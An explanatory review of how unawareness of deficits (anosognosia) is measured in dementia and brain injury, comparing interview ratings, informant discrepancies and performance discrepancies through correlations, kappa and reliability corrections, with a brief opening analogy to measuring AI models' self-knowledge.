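# Low agreement among measures of unawareness, and what it implies for people and for AI self-knowledge

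## Three ways to measure unawareness of one's own deficits

Some people with a brain disease or injury do not recognise a deficit it has caused, or how severe that deficit is. This is called unawareness, or anosognosia in clinical language. A man with Alzheimer's disease may miss appointments every week and report that his memory is fine. A woman whose left arm was paralysed by a stroke may insist that she can move it. Clinicians measure unawareness by interviewing the patient, or by comparing the patient's account with a relative's or with a test result. These three methods often disagree about the same person. Researchers who study AI language models face a similar difficulty, because they too have several ways of measuring what a model knows about its own abilities.

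*Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases* reports the case of a 72-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia. He said he had no unusual trouble with his memory. He knew his wife disagreed, answered every question willingly, and seemed puzzled that he needed testing. Unawareness of paralysis can be more striking. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, a 2025 review, describes patients who do not acknowledge that a limb is paralysed even when an examiner asks them to clap their hands. Some claim to have moved when they did not.

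On 11 June 1914, the French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two patients with paralysis of the left side to the Neurological Society of Paris and proposed the word anosognosia for their condition (Viader, *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*). In his careful wording, the patients did not know, or appeared not to know, that they were paralysed. Gainotti's *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (2026) credits him with seeing that the cause might be a lack of knowledge or a motivated denial that protects the patient. The case reports include an example of denial, a woman who also reported normal memory but later admitted that she had known about her difficulties and had been too anxious to say so. Before she admitted this, anyone relying on her answers would have scored her much like the 72-year-old man.

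Estimates of how common unawareness is vary widely. For unawareness of weakness on one side of the body soon after a stroke, *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) gives 10–18%, while *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites studies that found 33–58% and others that found 20–44%. For Alzheimer's disease, Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues (2025) give a range of 20–80% in *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*. They attribute the spread to differences in disease severity and in how researchers assessed awareness.

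In *Measuring Awareness in People With Dementia*, Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021) searched six databases for English-language studies that measured awareness in people with dementia. They found 345 articles and 76 named or standardised measures. Only 30 of the 76 had been developed and validated for people with dementia, and fewer than half of the articles (160) used one of those 30. Of the 325 quantitative articles, 55% compared questionnaires from the patient and someone who knew the patient well, 37% used a rating after an interview, and 24% compared a self-rating with measured performance. (Many articles used more than one measure.) Alexander and colleagues found no gold standard. Newer instruments include the *Healthcare Awareness Profile Interview* (Alexander, Martyr and Clare, 2024), which combines results from more than one method into a single profile, and the clinical tool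 described in *Development of the Clinical Insight Questionnaire* (Pennington, Ball and colleagues, 2025).

### How each score comes about

In *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2018), Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues gave the same 27 patients one measure of each kind.

Their interview rating was the Clinical Insight Rating Scale. A clinician talks separately with the patient and the caregiver, then judges how well the patient grasps four things: the reason for the visit, the cognitive deficits, the difficulties in everyday functioning, and how the deficits have progressed. The clinician may also draw on the patient's history and test results, and so weighs what the patient says against whatever else the clinician knows. Each item scores 0 for full insight, 1 for partial insight or 2 for none, so the total ranges from 0 to 8. Tondelli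 and colleagues counted a total of 2 or more as unawareness, which is a low bar, since partial insight on two items is enough. With the same cut-off, Tondelli, Galli and colleagues (2021), in *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms*, classed about four in five of their 148 dementia patients as unaware at the first visit.

The informant discrepancy came from the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia, which Migliorelli and colleagues introduced in *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (1995), where they classed 21 of 73 patients as unaware. Most of its 30 questions concern memory and daily life, such as trouble remembering appointments, handling money or finding one's way in new places. The rest concern changes in mood and behaviour, such as being more irritable. According to *The Italian Validation of the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia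 in Alzheimer's Disease* (Gambina, Valbusa and colleagues, 2015), the patient answers each question from 0 (never) to 3 (always), with the examiner's help if needed. The caregiver answers the same questions about the patient without knowing the patient's replies. Each form totals between 0 and 90, and the score is the caregiver's total minus the patient's.

A positive score means that the caregiver reports more trouble than the patient does, but scores can also be negative. Gambina and colleagues studied 130 people with Alzheimer's disease and classed 83 of them as aware. Of those 83, 27 rated at least some of their problems as worse than their caregivers did, and the more depressed patients tended to do this on more questions.

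Tondelli and colleagues measured the performance discrepancy with five tests of memory and executive function (planning, attention and the control of responses). In one, the patient hears a short story and tries to repeat it. After each test, the patient rated their performance from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The researchers used published norms to convert the actual result to the same scale and subtracted it from the self-rating. This difference, the self-appraisal discrepancy, runs from −4 (the patient thinks they did far worse than they did) to +4 (far better), and 0 means the two scores match. Other researchers ask for a prediction before the test, such as how many words from a list the patient expects to remember.

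The subtraction assumes that a patient's "very poor" means the same thing as the lowest normed score, although the patient may be comparing the attempt with how their memory was last year, and the norms compare it with other people's attempts. The possible results also depend on performance, because a patient whose normed score is 0 can be accurate or overconfident but cannot underestimate.

### One patient, three scores

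A hypothetical 76-year-old woman with mild Alzheimer's disease tells the clinician that she has come because her memory is failing and that it is getting worse. She only partly acknowledges that this causes trouble at home. The clinician scores that item 1 and the others 0. Her total of 1 out of 8 is below the cut-off of 2, so she counts as aware on the interview.

On the questionnaire her answers add up to 14 and her husband's to 38, a discrepancy of 24. Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues (2024), in *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, classed patients with a discrepancy of 14 or more as unaware, so by that rule she is unaware.

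Then she hears the story, repeats what she can, and rates her attempt 1 out of 4. Her normed score is also 1, so the discrepancy is 0 and she judged her own performance accurately.

| | Interview rating | Informant discrepancy | Performance discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the patient | Why are you here, and what has changed? | How often do you have this problem? | How well did you do on that test? |
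| Yardstick | The clinician's judgement | The caregiver's answers | A normed test score |
| Moment of asking | At a consultation, about life in general | On a questionnaire, about daily life | Just after the test |
| Possible scores | 0 to 8 | −90 to +90 | −4 to +4 |
| Invented patient | 1 | 38 − 14 = 24 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Result | Aware | Unaware | Aware |

All three measures start from the patient's own report. They differ in what that report is compared with, what the patient is asked, and when. The timing matters because many researchers think that interviews and questionnaires reflect lasting beliefs about oneself (stored self-knowledge), whereas a rating given around the time of a test reflects the ability to judge a performance as it happens (online monitoring). The interview and questionnaire also overlap, because the caregiver's account supplies one side of the questionnaire score and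 informs the interview rating, but it is not used in the test comparison.

All three of the woman's scores could be accurate. She may know that her memory is poor and correctly judge how she did on a recall test a minute ago, yet have little idea how many appointments she misses in a month, because she doesn't notice missing an appointment she has forgotten. She could also be right and her husband wrong. Gambina and colleagues found that caregivers under more strain tended to give scores that indicated more unawareness, although the effect was weak and strain increased with the severity of the illness and the hours of care.

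Her results also depend on the cutoffs. In earlier work with the same questionnaire, a patient needed a discrepancy above 32 to count as unaware, and scores from 15 to 31 were "borderline". Under that rule, her 24 would be borderline, and so would the scores of most of the 14 patients whom Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues classed as unaware, since those scores averaged 22. A different cutoff would change her interview result too. Some researchers have counted any score above 0 as a degree of unawareness, and by that standard her 1 makes her unaware.

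Gambina and colleagues used a different rule again. They ignored the total and looked only at the 16 questions on memory and the more complex everyday activities. They classified a patient as unaware if the caregiver's answer was at least two points higher than the patient's on four or more of these questions. Under this rule, the woman could be classified either way with the same 24 points. If they come from 24 one-point gaps, no question qualifies and she is classified as aware. If they come from twelve two-point gaps, she is classified as unaware as long as at least four of those gaps are among the 16 questions.

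### What agreement between the methods would mean

One patient with conflicting scores proves little, because even two excellent measures will disagree about people close to a cut-off. It is more useful to compare the measures across many patients, usually by calculating a correlation. Researchers express each score as a distance from the group's average on that measure, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). They then multiply each patient's two distances together and average the products. The result is 1 if both measures put patients in the same order with the same relative gaps, 0 if high scores on one don't tend to go with either high or low scores on the other, and −1 if the order is reversed with the same relative gaps.

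Squaring the correlation between two measures gives their shared variance, the proportion of the variation between people on one measure that the other accounts for. If the correlation is 0.5, the shared variance is 0.25, so each measure leaves three quarters of the variation in the other unexplained.

The correlation between two measures does not depend on their averages or cut-offs. If every caregiver in a study added ten points to the questionnaire score, its correlation with the interview rating would not change, but many patients would move from aware to unaware. Two methods can therefore correlate well and still give very different estimates of how common unawareness is, so the wide prevalence ranges do not by themselves show that the methods rank patients differently.

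The ranking matters because unawareness is a construct, a trait that researchers can't observe directly and so infer from scores. If the interview, the questionnaire and the test comparison all reflect the same trait, patients who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The degree to which they do is called the measures' convergent validity.

In Gambina and colleagues' study, three neurologists classed each patient as aware or unaware using a four-level interview scale, which runs from readily admitting memory problems to angrily insisting there are none. Other examiners gave the questionnaire. The four-question rule matched the neurologists' judgement for 42 of the 47 patients they thought unaware and 78 of the 83 they thought aware. This agreement is strong, but these are the two methods one would most expect to agree, because both rely on how patients see their problems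 in general, not on how they judge a particular performance.

The results are less consistent when the third method is included. In the 27 patients whom Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues tested, correlations between different kinds of instruments ranged from 0.16 to 0.61. The problem also occurs outside dementia. *Impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (Dromer, Kheloufi and Azouvi, 2021) reviewed 95 articles on people with head injuries and found that the scales used, mostly structured interviews and comparisons with a relative's answers, correlate only moderately.

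## How closely the measures agree in dementia and brain injury

When researchers give several of these measures to the same people, interview ratings and informant discrepancies usually agree moderately, and sometimes well. Performance discrepancies agree only weakly with either. The evidence comes from a small number of studies, most with 27 to 130 patients, and several results don't fit this pattern.

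### Rankings in dementia

In one of the broadest comparisons, *Multidimensional Assessment of Awareness in Early-Stage Dementia*, Linda Clare and colleagues (2011) used seven measures with 101 people with early-stage dementia. The measures included an interview rating and two informant discrepancies, one for memory and one for everyday activities. To measure online monitoring, the researchers gave people memory tests, asked them to rate how well they had done, and expressed the rating and the actual result as a ratio. This performance ratio serves the same purpose as a performance discrepancy but uses division instead of subtraction.

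The measures were related only to a limited extent. The table gives the sizes of three of the correlations but omits their signs, because a high score means awareness on some measures and unawareness on others. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval, the range of true correlations that fits reasonably well with a result from 101 people.

| Pair of measures | Correlation (size) | Shared variance | 95% interval |
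|---|---|---|---|
| Informant discrepancy for memory, interview rating | 0.44 | 19% | 0.27 to 0.59 |
| Informant discrepancy for memory, performance ratio on memory tests | 0.42 | 18% | 0.24 to 0.57 |
| Informant discrepancy for daily activities, performance ratio on memory tests | 0.11 | 1% | −0.09 to 0.30 |

The informant discrepancy for memory correlated about as strongly with the performance ratio (0.42) as with the interview rating, which goes against the usual pattern. The discrepancy between patients' and carers' answers about daily activities correlated only 0.11 with the performance ratio. Both discrepancies come from the same method, so the method alone can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the tests measured memory, and only one of the two questionnaires was about memory.

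Clare and colleagues then used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar sets of scores, and got three groups that differed in degree of awareness. People with less awareness tended to be older and less anxious, to score lower on cognitive tests, and to have carers under more stress. The three groups are limited evidence that awareness is a single trait, because cluster analysis produces groups from any data. Measures that correlate even modestly will tend to split people into low, middle and high.

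The researchers also used an emotional Stroop task, which can measure awareness without asking about it. In this task, people name the ink colour of printed words. They are slower when a word's meaning catches their attention, so a delay on dementia-related words, compared with neutral words, suggests that the dementia-related words mean something to them. The three groups did not differ on this measure, so people who said little that showed awareness apparently reacted to the words much as the others did. This could mean that they know more than they report, but someone may also react to "dementia" because it is a frightening word, without applying it to themselves.

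Tondelli and colleagues studied far fewer people, 27 in all (15 with mild cognitive impairment and 12 with Alzheimer's disease), but they published every correlation among their measures. The interview rating and the informant discrepancy correlated at 0.61, the highest correlation between any two measures of unawareness. Correlations involving the five performance discrepancies were mostly lower.

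| Test that the patient rated | Correlation with informant discrepancy | Correlation with interview rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a list of words | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Recalling a short story | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Redrawing a complex figure from memory | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Standard Stroop test (attention and self-control) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Frontal Assessment Battery (several short tasks of executive function) | 0.59 | 0.34 |
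| Average | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The five performance discrepancies agreed even less with one another, with an average correlation of 0.24. For example, patients who overrated their recall of the story were hardly more likely than others to overrate themselves on the Stroop test (0.11). So the performance method ranks patients differently depending on the test, as well as differing from interviews and questionnaires.

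With 27 people, all these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.36, calculated with Fisher's z-transformation, runs from about −0.02 to 0.65. The true correlation could therefore be zero, or as high as the 0.61 found between interview and questionnaire. The interval for that correlation is about 0.30 to 0.80. Researchers would need about 300 patients to estimate a correlation of 0.36 to within 0.1 either way.

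Sample size also affects what it means that most of the correlations were "not significant". Tondelli and colleagues tested many correlations at once, so they required a p-value below 0.003. In a sample of 27, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to meet that standard. Only two correlations between measures of unawareness did so, 0.61 between the interview and the questionnaire and 0.59 between the questionnaire and the Frontal Assessment Battery discrepancy.

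Tondelli and colleagues suggest that the battery stands out because it consists of several short tasks. A patient who has to sum up a mixed set of tasks may fall back on a general belief about their abilities, which the questionnaire also draws on. Their published figures allow a different explanation. Patients who did badly on the battery tended to have high informant discrepancies (the correlation was −0.75) and also tended to overrate themselves on it (−0.82), in part because the researchers subtract the test score to get the performance discrepancy. The partial correlation between the informant and battery discrepancies, which estimates how closely they would agree among patients with the same battery score, is about −0.06. The best agreement between a performance measure and an informant measure in this study could therefore arise entirely because both rise as executive function gets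 worse, although a partial correlation from 27 patients is very uncertain.

### The brain scans in the same 27 patients

Tondelli and colleagues also scanned their patients' brains. For each of the seven scores (the interview rating, the informant discrepancy and the five performance discrepancies), they looked for places where patients with higher unawareness had less grey matter, after allowing for age and scores on a short test of general cognition. They found this pattern in the right hippocampus, part of a temporal lobe system essential for forming new memories, for all seven scores. They took this as support for a single mechanism, in which memory loss damages patients' knowledge of their own recent lives, so their picture of themselves stops being updated, and each method detects the result.

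If that is right, the low correlations matter less, because seven imperfect measures could all reflect the same cause. But there is reason for caution, because the area common to all seven scores was only six voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), and 37 voxels were common to five of them. Also, only the results for the questionnaire and the Frontal Assessment Battery survived correction for the many places tested. The other five met a looser standard.

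In general, a shared brain region is also weak evidence of a shared trait. If two measures each correlate at 0.5 with the volume of the hippocampus, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The performance discrepancies have a further problem, because hippocampal damage lowers memory test scores, which raises the discrepancy even if the patient's self-rating stays the same. In this sample, the discrepancy for story recall correlated at −0.66 with story recall itself. Allowing for general cognition removes only some of this effect. Tondelli and colleagues call any mechanistic interpretation of their results speculative.

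### Larger samples and unreliable yardsticks

A larger study by Hannesdottir and Morris (2007), *Primary and Secondary Anosognosia for Memory Impairment in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, assessed 92 patients and 92 matched people without the disease, using all three methods. Tondelli and colleagues report that only the interview rating and the informant discrepancy correlated with each other. The performance discrepancy was instead associated with patients' memory scores and with intrusion errors, in which a patient "recalls" something that was never on the list. Leicht, Berwig and Gertz (2010) found similar results in 32 patients.

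Finding no significant correlation in 92 patients is more informative than finding none in 27. If Hannesdottir and Morris used the conventional 5% threshold, any correlation above about 0.2 would have counted as significant. If the true correlation were 0.30, the average between interview and performance measures in the study by Tondelli and colleagues, roughly five out of six studies of this size would find a significant correlation. These results therefore suggest that the true correlation between performance discrepancies and the other two measures is probably somewhat below 0.30, though they do not rule out 0.30.

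Hannesdottir and Morris took their results as support for separating stored self-knowledge from online monitoring. They thought failures of memory or executive function mainly disrupt online monitoring. Their data fit this account, but we would expect the performance discrepancy to be linked to memory scores anyway, because researchers calculate it by comparing a self-estimate with a memory result.

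Informants and tests can also disagree because relatives miss problems too. *Executive anosognosia in progressive supranuclear palsy versus Parkinson's disease* (2026) compared reports of everyday executive problems with results on executive tests, in Parkinson's disease and in progressive supranuclear palsy, a rarer disease that affects movement, balance and thinking. Patients with Parkinson's disease reported more problems than their test results suggested (0.94 on a standardised scale), and so did their informants (0.79). Patients with progressive supranuclear palsy reported fewer (−0.64), as did their informants (−0.51).

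An informant discrepancy would miss much of the unawareness in this second disease. If patient and relative underestimate the problem by a similar amount, their ratings differ little. A researcher comparing the two methods would see weak agreement and might conclude that they measure different kinds of awareness. The simpler explanation is that one of the methods compares patients against an inaccurate standard.

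### Rankings after brain injury

Studies of head injury rely heavily on the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview. A clinician or trained researcher asks people about their deficits, what those deficits mean for daily life, and their goals. Each part scores from 0 (no problem with awareness) to 3 (severe), for a total of 0 to 9. Two studies compared this interview with the difference between people's self-ratings and an informant's ratings of them, and got rather different results.

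Bogod, Mateer and Macdonald (2003), in *Self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, used the Dysexecutive Questionnaire, a measure of executive problems. They described the relationship between the questionnaire discrepancy and the interview as "significant, albeit marginal". The interview score was more closely related to tests of frontal lobe function and predicted the severity of the injury. The usual claim that interviews and informant measures agree well therefore does not hold for this pair of instruments.

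In contrast, Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance between the Awareness Questionnaire and Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview*, found a correlation of 0.65 between the two measures. They used existing records of 80 people with moderate to severe head injuries who were living in the community, on average 3.6 years after the injury, and had completed both measures in the same session. The Awareness Questionnaire has 17 items on how the person's abilities now compare with those before the injury, rated from "much worse" to "much better". The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.50 to 0.76, so this is fairly solid evidence of agreement.

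The choice of questionnaire may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The Awareness Questionnaire covers movement, the senses, thinking, behaviour and mood, so it matches the scope of a general interview about deficits more closely than a questionnaire on executive problems does. Ownsworth and colleagues also had relatives fill in a checklist of changes since the injury, which helped the researchers score the interview. The same relatives supplied their side of the questionnaire, so an unusually pessimistic relative could have raised both scores.

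#### What the choice of informant does

Sherer, Hart and Nick (2003), in *Measurement of impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, show how much measured unawareness depends on the informant and on the questionnaire. They studied 129 people in inpatient rehabilitation, as soon as the confusion and memory loss that follow a severe head injury had cleared. They used the Awareness Questionnaire and the Patient Competency Rating Scale, which asks how easily the patient can do various things. For each questionnaire, they compared the patient's answers with a relative's and with a clinician's, which gave four discrepancy scores.

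The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, lists the correlations in its database of clinical measures. Discrepancies based on the same questionnaire but different informants correlated at 0.64 and 0.65. Those based on the same informant but different questionnaires correlated at 0.61 for clinicians and 0.50 for relatives. When both differed, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.37. All four scores are informant discrepancies, and a researcher could reasonably have picked any of them to represent the method. Yet some pairs agreed no better than Tondelli and colleagues' performance discrepancies agreed with their questionnaire.

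Even the higher figures overstate how closely relatives and clinicians agreed about the patients. Their ratings correlated at 0.36 on one questionnaire and 0.44 on the other. The discrepancies correlate more strongly because both are calculated by subtraction using the same number, the patient's own rating. Suppose the patient's, relative's and clinician's ratings all have the same spread, and the patient's rating is unrelated to the other two (in this sample the four correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.11). If the relative's and clinician's ratings correlate at r, the two discrepancies will correlate at (1 + r) / 2. An r of 0.36 or 0.44 gives about 0.68 or 0.72, close to the 0.64 and 0.65 that Sherer, Hart and Nick found. If the relative's and clinician's ratings were uncorrelated, the formula would still give 0.5.

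Sherer, Hart and Nick also checked the discrepancies against ratings of how employable patients were at discharge. The patient–clinician discrepancies from the two questionnaires predicted these ratings about equally well, with values of 0.22 and 0.20 on an index from 0 (no predictive value) to 1. The researchers judged patient–clinician discrepancies to be more valid than patient–family ones soon after an injury. One plausible reason is that relatives have by then seen little of how the patient copes outside hospital.

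Two questionnaires can agree much better than this when the same relative completes both. Salazar-Frías, Rodríguez Bailón and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Awareness Scale for Basic and Instrumental Activities of Daily Living*, gave a new questionnaire and the Patient Competency Rating Scale to 54 people with brain injuries and their relatives. Across the total scores and subscales, the patient-relative discrepancies on the two questionnaires correlated at between 0.51 and 0.80. The correlations of 0.61 and 0.65 between interviews and questionnaires look high for this field, since even two instruments of the same type, answered by the same patients and relatives, correlated at 0.80 at most.

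#### All three methods after a head injury

Few researchers have used all three methods with people who have head injuries. In one such study of 37 patients and 33 healthy people, the team calculated discrepancies on three questionnaires, gave the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview, and asked people to predict or estimate their performance on two cognitive tasks. The questionnaire discrepancies correlated strongly with one another and less strongly with the interview. Patients' predictions of their task performance did not correlate significantly with any of the other measures.

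On average, the patients did not overestimate their performance on the tasks, although the questionnaires had detected unawareness in the same people. The two methods therefore gave different results for the group as well as for individuals. The lack of a significant correlation is weaker evidence of disagreement, because in a sample of 37 a true correlation of about 0.3 would reach significance only about half the time. The result is therefore compatible with the modest agreement that Tondelli and colleagues found in dementia.

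### Who counts as unaware

Clinicians often need a yes or no answer, for example when deciding whether a patient needs someone else to manage their medicines. Whether two measures give the same answer depends on their cut-offs as well as on how they rank patients.

In *Evaluation of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2012), Oriol Turró-Garriga and colleagues assessed people with Alzheimer's disease using both the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia and the Experimenter Rating Scale, a rating by the examiner. Among people with mild disease, 13.6% counted as unaware on the examiner's rating and 17.3% on the questionnaire. In moderate disease the figures were 44.2% and 55.8%. The share of people counted as unaware therefore varied much more with the severity of the disease than with the method, which may help explain why prevalence estimates in the literature range so widely. Gallingani and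 colleagues note that precise estimates by method and by stage of disease are still lacking.

Turró-Garriga and colleagues measured agreement on individual patients with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two methods give the same label to a proportion p of patients, and would agree on a proportion c by chance alone, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two methods had a kappa of 0.7. The percentages fit a sample of 81 people with mild disease and 43 with moderate disease, and in such a sample a kappa of 0.7 means that the methods gave the same label to nearly nine patients in ten. Disagreement was more common among patients who were less able to manage everyday tasks.

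A kappa of 0.7 is close to the most one could expect. Turró-Garriga et al. (2014), in *Abridged Scale for the Screening Anosognosia in Patients With Dementia*, cut a questionnaire from 30 questions to nine and compared the two versions in 352 patients. The kappa was only 0.80, even though the nine questions came from the original. Gambina and colleagues found slightly higher agreement between a questionnaire rule and neurologists' judgement. The labels matched for 120 of 130 patients, and their counts give a kappa of about 0.83.

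Agreement on labels was lower in the study by Ownsworth and colleagues. They tried a range of cut-offs on both instruments to find those that matched best. Their counts for the 80 patients give the following values of kappa.

| Cut-off on interview (0 to 9) | Cut-off on questionnaire discrepancy | Unaware on interview | Unaware on questionnaire | Same label on both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
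| 2 or more | 2 or more | 48 | 47 | 61 (76%) | 0.51 |
| 3 or more | 4 or more | 36 | 38 | 64 (80%) | 0.60 |
| 4 or more | 9 or more | 21 | 27 | 66 (83%) | 0.59 |
| 5 or more | 12 or more | 10 | 21 | 67 (84%) | 0.50 |

Ownsworth and colleagues describe the agreement as good because it reached 80% or more in three of the four comparisons. The percentage rises steadily down the table, but kappa doesn't. With the strictest cut-offs, most people count as aware on both instruments, so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Fifty-eight people count as aware on both, but the instruments agree much less about who is unaware. Only nine of the 21 people who count as unaware on the questionnaire also do so on the interview.

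These are also best-case figures, since the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same 80 people, and other cut-offs could give much worse results. Earlier researchers had suggested that, for hospital inpatients, a discrepancy below 20 on the Awareness Questionnaire meant mild or no unawareness. Only 17 of the 80 people in this study had a discrepancy of 13 or more, so the inpatient rule would class at least 63 of them as having mild or no unawareness. The interview, with its cut-off of 3, would still label 36 as unaware. Changing the cut-offs would not change the correlation of 0.65.

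Ownsworth and colleagues also report an area under the curve of about 88%, a figure that does not depend on any one questionnaire cut-off. It means that if we pick at random one person who is unaware on the interview (a score of 3 or more) and one who is not, the unaware person will have the larger questionnaire discrepancy about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a good result, and it is compatible with 16 mismatched labels out of 80 because many people score close to one cut-off or the other.

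A researcher who has several measures also has to decide how to combine them. With the cut-offs of 3 and 4 in the table, 29 of the 80 people (36%) were unaware on both instruments and 45 (56%) on at least one. *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* (2025) used the more inclusive rule, counting participants as unaware if any one of the three methods indicated unawareness. For the interview rating, a physician and a neuropsychologist each gave a yes or no and classed the person as aware if they had any doubt, which partly offsets how inclusive the rule is.

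The less the measures agree, the more the rule for combining them affects how many patients count as unaware. Suppose each of three measures labels 20% of patients as unaware. If the measures agree perfectly, 20% of patients count as unaware whether the researcher requires at least one measure or all three. If the measures are unrelated, 49% count as unaware under the first rule and fewer than 1% under the second.

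## How much of the disagreement is measurement error

Every score in these studies contains some error. A patient may misunderstand a question, or a clinician may give a 1 where a colleague would have given a 2. Even if an interview and a questionnaire measured the same trait, these errors would keep them from ranking patients identically. Some of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from measurement error rather than from the nature of unawareness, and how much depends on how reliable the measures are.

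### What error does to a correlation

Psychologists usually think of a score as a true value plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from their true values, so if a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation in its scores is error. Random errors on two measures are unrelated, so they don't make the scores rise and fall together, but they do spread out the scores on each measure. A correlation compares how much two sets of scores move together with how spread out they are, so the extra spread makes it smaller. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give the standard formula, which comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

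observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, a perfect true correlation shows up as 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.4. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true one.

We can try this on the correlation of 0.44 that Clare and colleagues found in 2011 between the informant discrepancy for memory and the interview rating. The patient's and relative's versions of the memory questionnaire have internal consistencies of 0.87 and 0.92. Internal consistency measures how strongly the answers to a questionnaire's items correlate, and researchers often use it to estimate reliability.

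The discrepancy is less reliable than the ratings that go into it, because subtraction removes what the two ratings have in common and keeps the errors of both. If the ratings have the same spread and correlate at r, the reliability of their difference is (average reliability − r) / (1 − r). Assuming that patients' and relatives' ratings correlate at 0.2, this gives (0.895 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.87. For the interview, the kappa of 0.85 between raters can stand in for reliability. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.44 by the square root of 0.87 × 0.85, which is 0.86, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.51. This raises the shared variance from 19% to 26%.

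The corrected correlation depends little on the assumed 0.2. In *Predictors of Awareness of Functional Ability in People with Dementia*, Martyr, Gamble and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of everyday abilities from 1,227 people with dementia and their informants, and the spreads they published imply that the two sets of ratings correlate at about 0.5. Using 0.5 instead lowers the reliability of the discrepancy to 0.79 and raises the corrected correlation only to 0.54.

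Two other problems matter more. Clare and colleagues scaled their differences instead of using the formula's plain subtraction, so 0.87 is only an approximation. Also, neither reliability figure captures change over time. A patient who is anxious one morning may answer every item gloomily, which leaves internal consistency high. Raters may agree perfectly about an interview that would have gone differently a month later. The true reliabilities are therefore probably lower and the correction larger. The table shows the result for the same observed correlation of 0.44 if both measures were less reliable.

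| Reliability of each measure | Estimated true correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (the estimate above) | 0.51 | 26% |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 54% |
| 0.44 | 1.00 | 100% |

Error could explain all of the disagreement only if both reliabilities were as low as 0.44, which is unlikely for the questionnaire at least. When Hedge and colleagues gave healthy students an impulsivity questionnaire twice, three weeks apart, its five scales had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91. People with dementia may be less consistent than students, but they would have to be far less consistent for the reliability to fall to 0.44.

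### Small samples and narrow ranges

Random error in the scores pulls correlations towards zero. A small sample can push a correlation in either direction, and correcting for reliability doesn't help with this, because it increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. The 95% interval around 0.44 was 0.27 to 0.59, and the correction widens it to about 0.31 to 0.69.

Two small studies of healthy people found correlations of opposite sign between the same two tasks, both of which measure how readily people explore unfamiliar options. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* reports a pilot study of 38 people in which the scores correlated at 0.44. An earlier study of 56 people had found −0.33. The pilot's researchers took the contradiction as a warning about small samples. But the 95% intervals (0.14 to 0.67 and −0.55 to −0.07) don't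 overlap, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Differences in how the two teams ran the tasks or recruited people may also have contributed.

Reliability also depends on who takes part, because it reflects how much people truly differ as well as the size of the errors. If an interview rating has a reliability of 0.85 in a group ranging from fully aware to completely unaware, the same errors give a reliability of about 0.59 in a group whose true values are spread half as widely. Correlations also shrink in narrower groups. If two measures correlate at 0.60 in the wide group, they will correlate at only about 0.35 in patients whose scores on one of the measures are spread half as widely.

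This probably affected Tondelli and colleagues. Their patients averaged 1.4 out of 8 on the interview scale, and the 15 with mild cognitive impairment had an average informant discrepancy of −3.0, meaning they reported slightly more trouble than their caregivers did. The sample had little unawareness for the measures to agree about. A low ceiling on a scale has a similar effect. *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia* (Alexander, Martyr and colleagues, 2023) used a checklist of nine common difficulties, and the most common caregiver total was nine. In most couples whose totals matched, both partners had ticked nearly every item, but they could still have disagreed widely about how severe the difficulties were.

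### Relatives as a source of error

Unlike random error, bias in the relative's answers can raise the agreement between measures as well as lower it. The best evidence on the size of this bias comes from IDEAL, a large British study of people with mild-to-moderate dementia. Martyr et al. and Alexander et al. both used its data.

Martyr and colleagues used a questionnaire about activities such as handling money, with totals from 0 to 33. People with dementia gave themselves 10.0 on average and their informants gave them 17.8. About 82% rated themselves as less impaired than their informants did and 14% as more impaired. The gap was 0.22 points wider for each extra point on a 60-point scale of carer stress, or 0.13 points wider after adjusting for other characteristics of the pair. Carers' stress scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a carer one standard deviation above average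 in stress would have a gap one or two points wider than average. The standard deviation of the gap was 8.1 points, so stress on its own accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in the gap.

Even this 7% may not all be bias. A carer under strain may exaggerate the patient's problems, but living with someone who denies their problems is also stressful. Alexander and colleagues, who studied 1,038 couples living together, could not separate the two explanations, although they describe some evidence that favours exaggeration. Researchers had earlier classified awareness in the same cohort from the patients' answers alone and found no link with carer stress. Other studies had found that carers' burden was more closely related to their ratings of a patient's abilities than to objective measures of those abilities.

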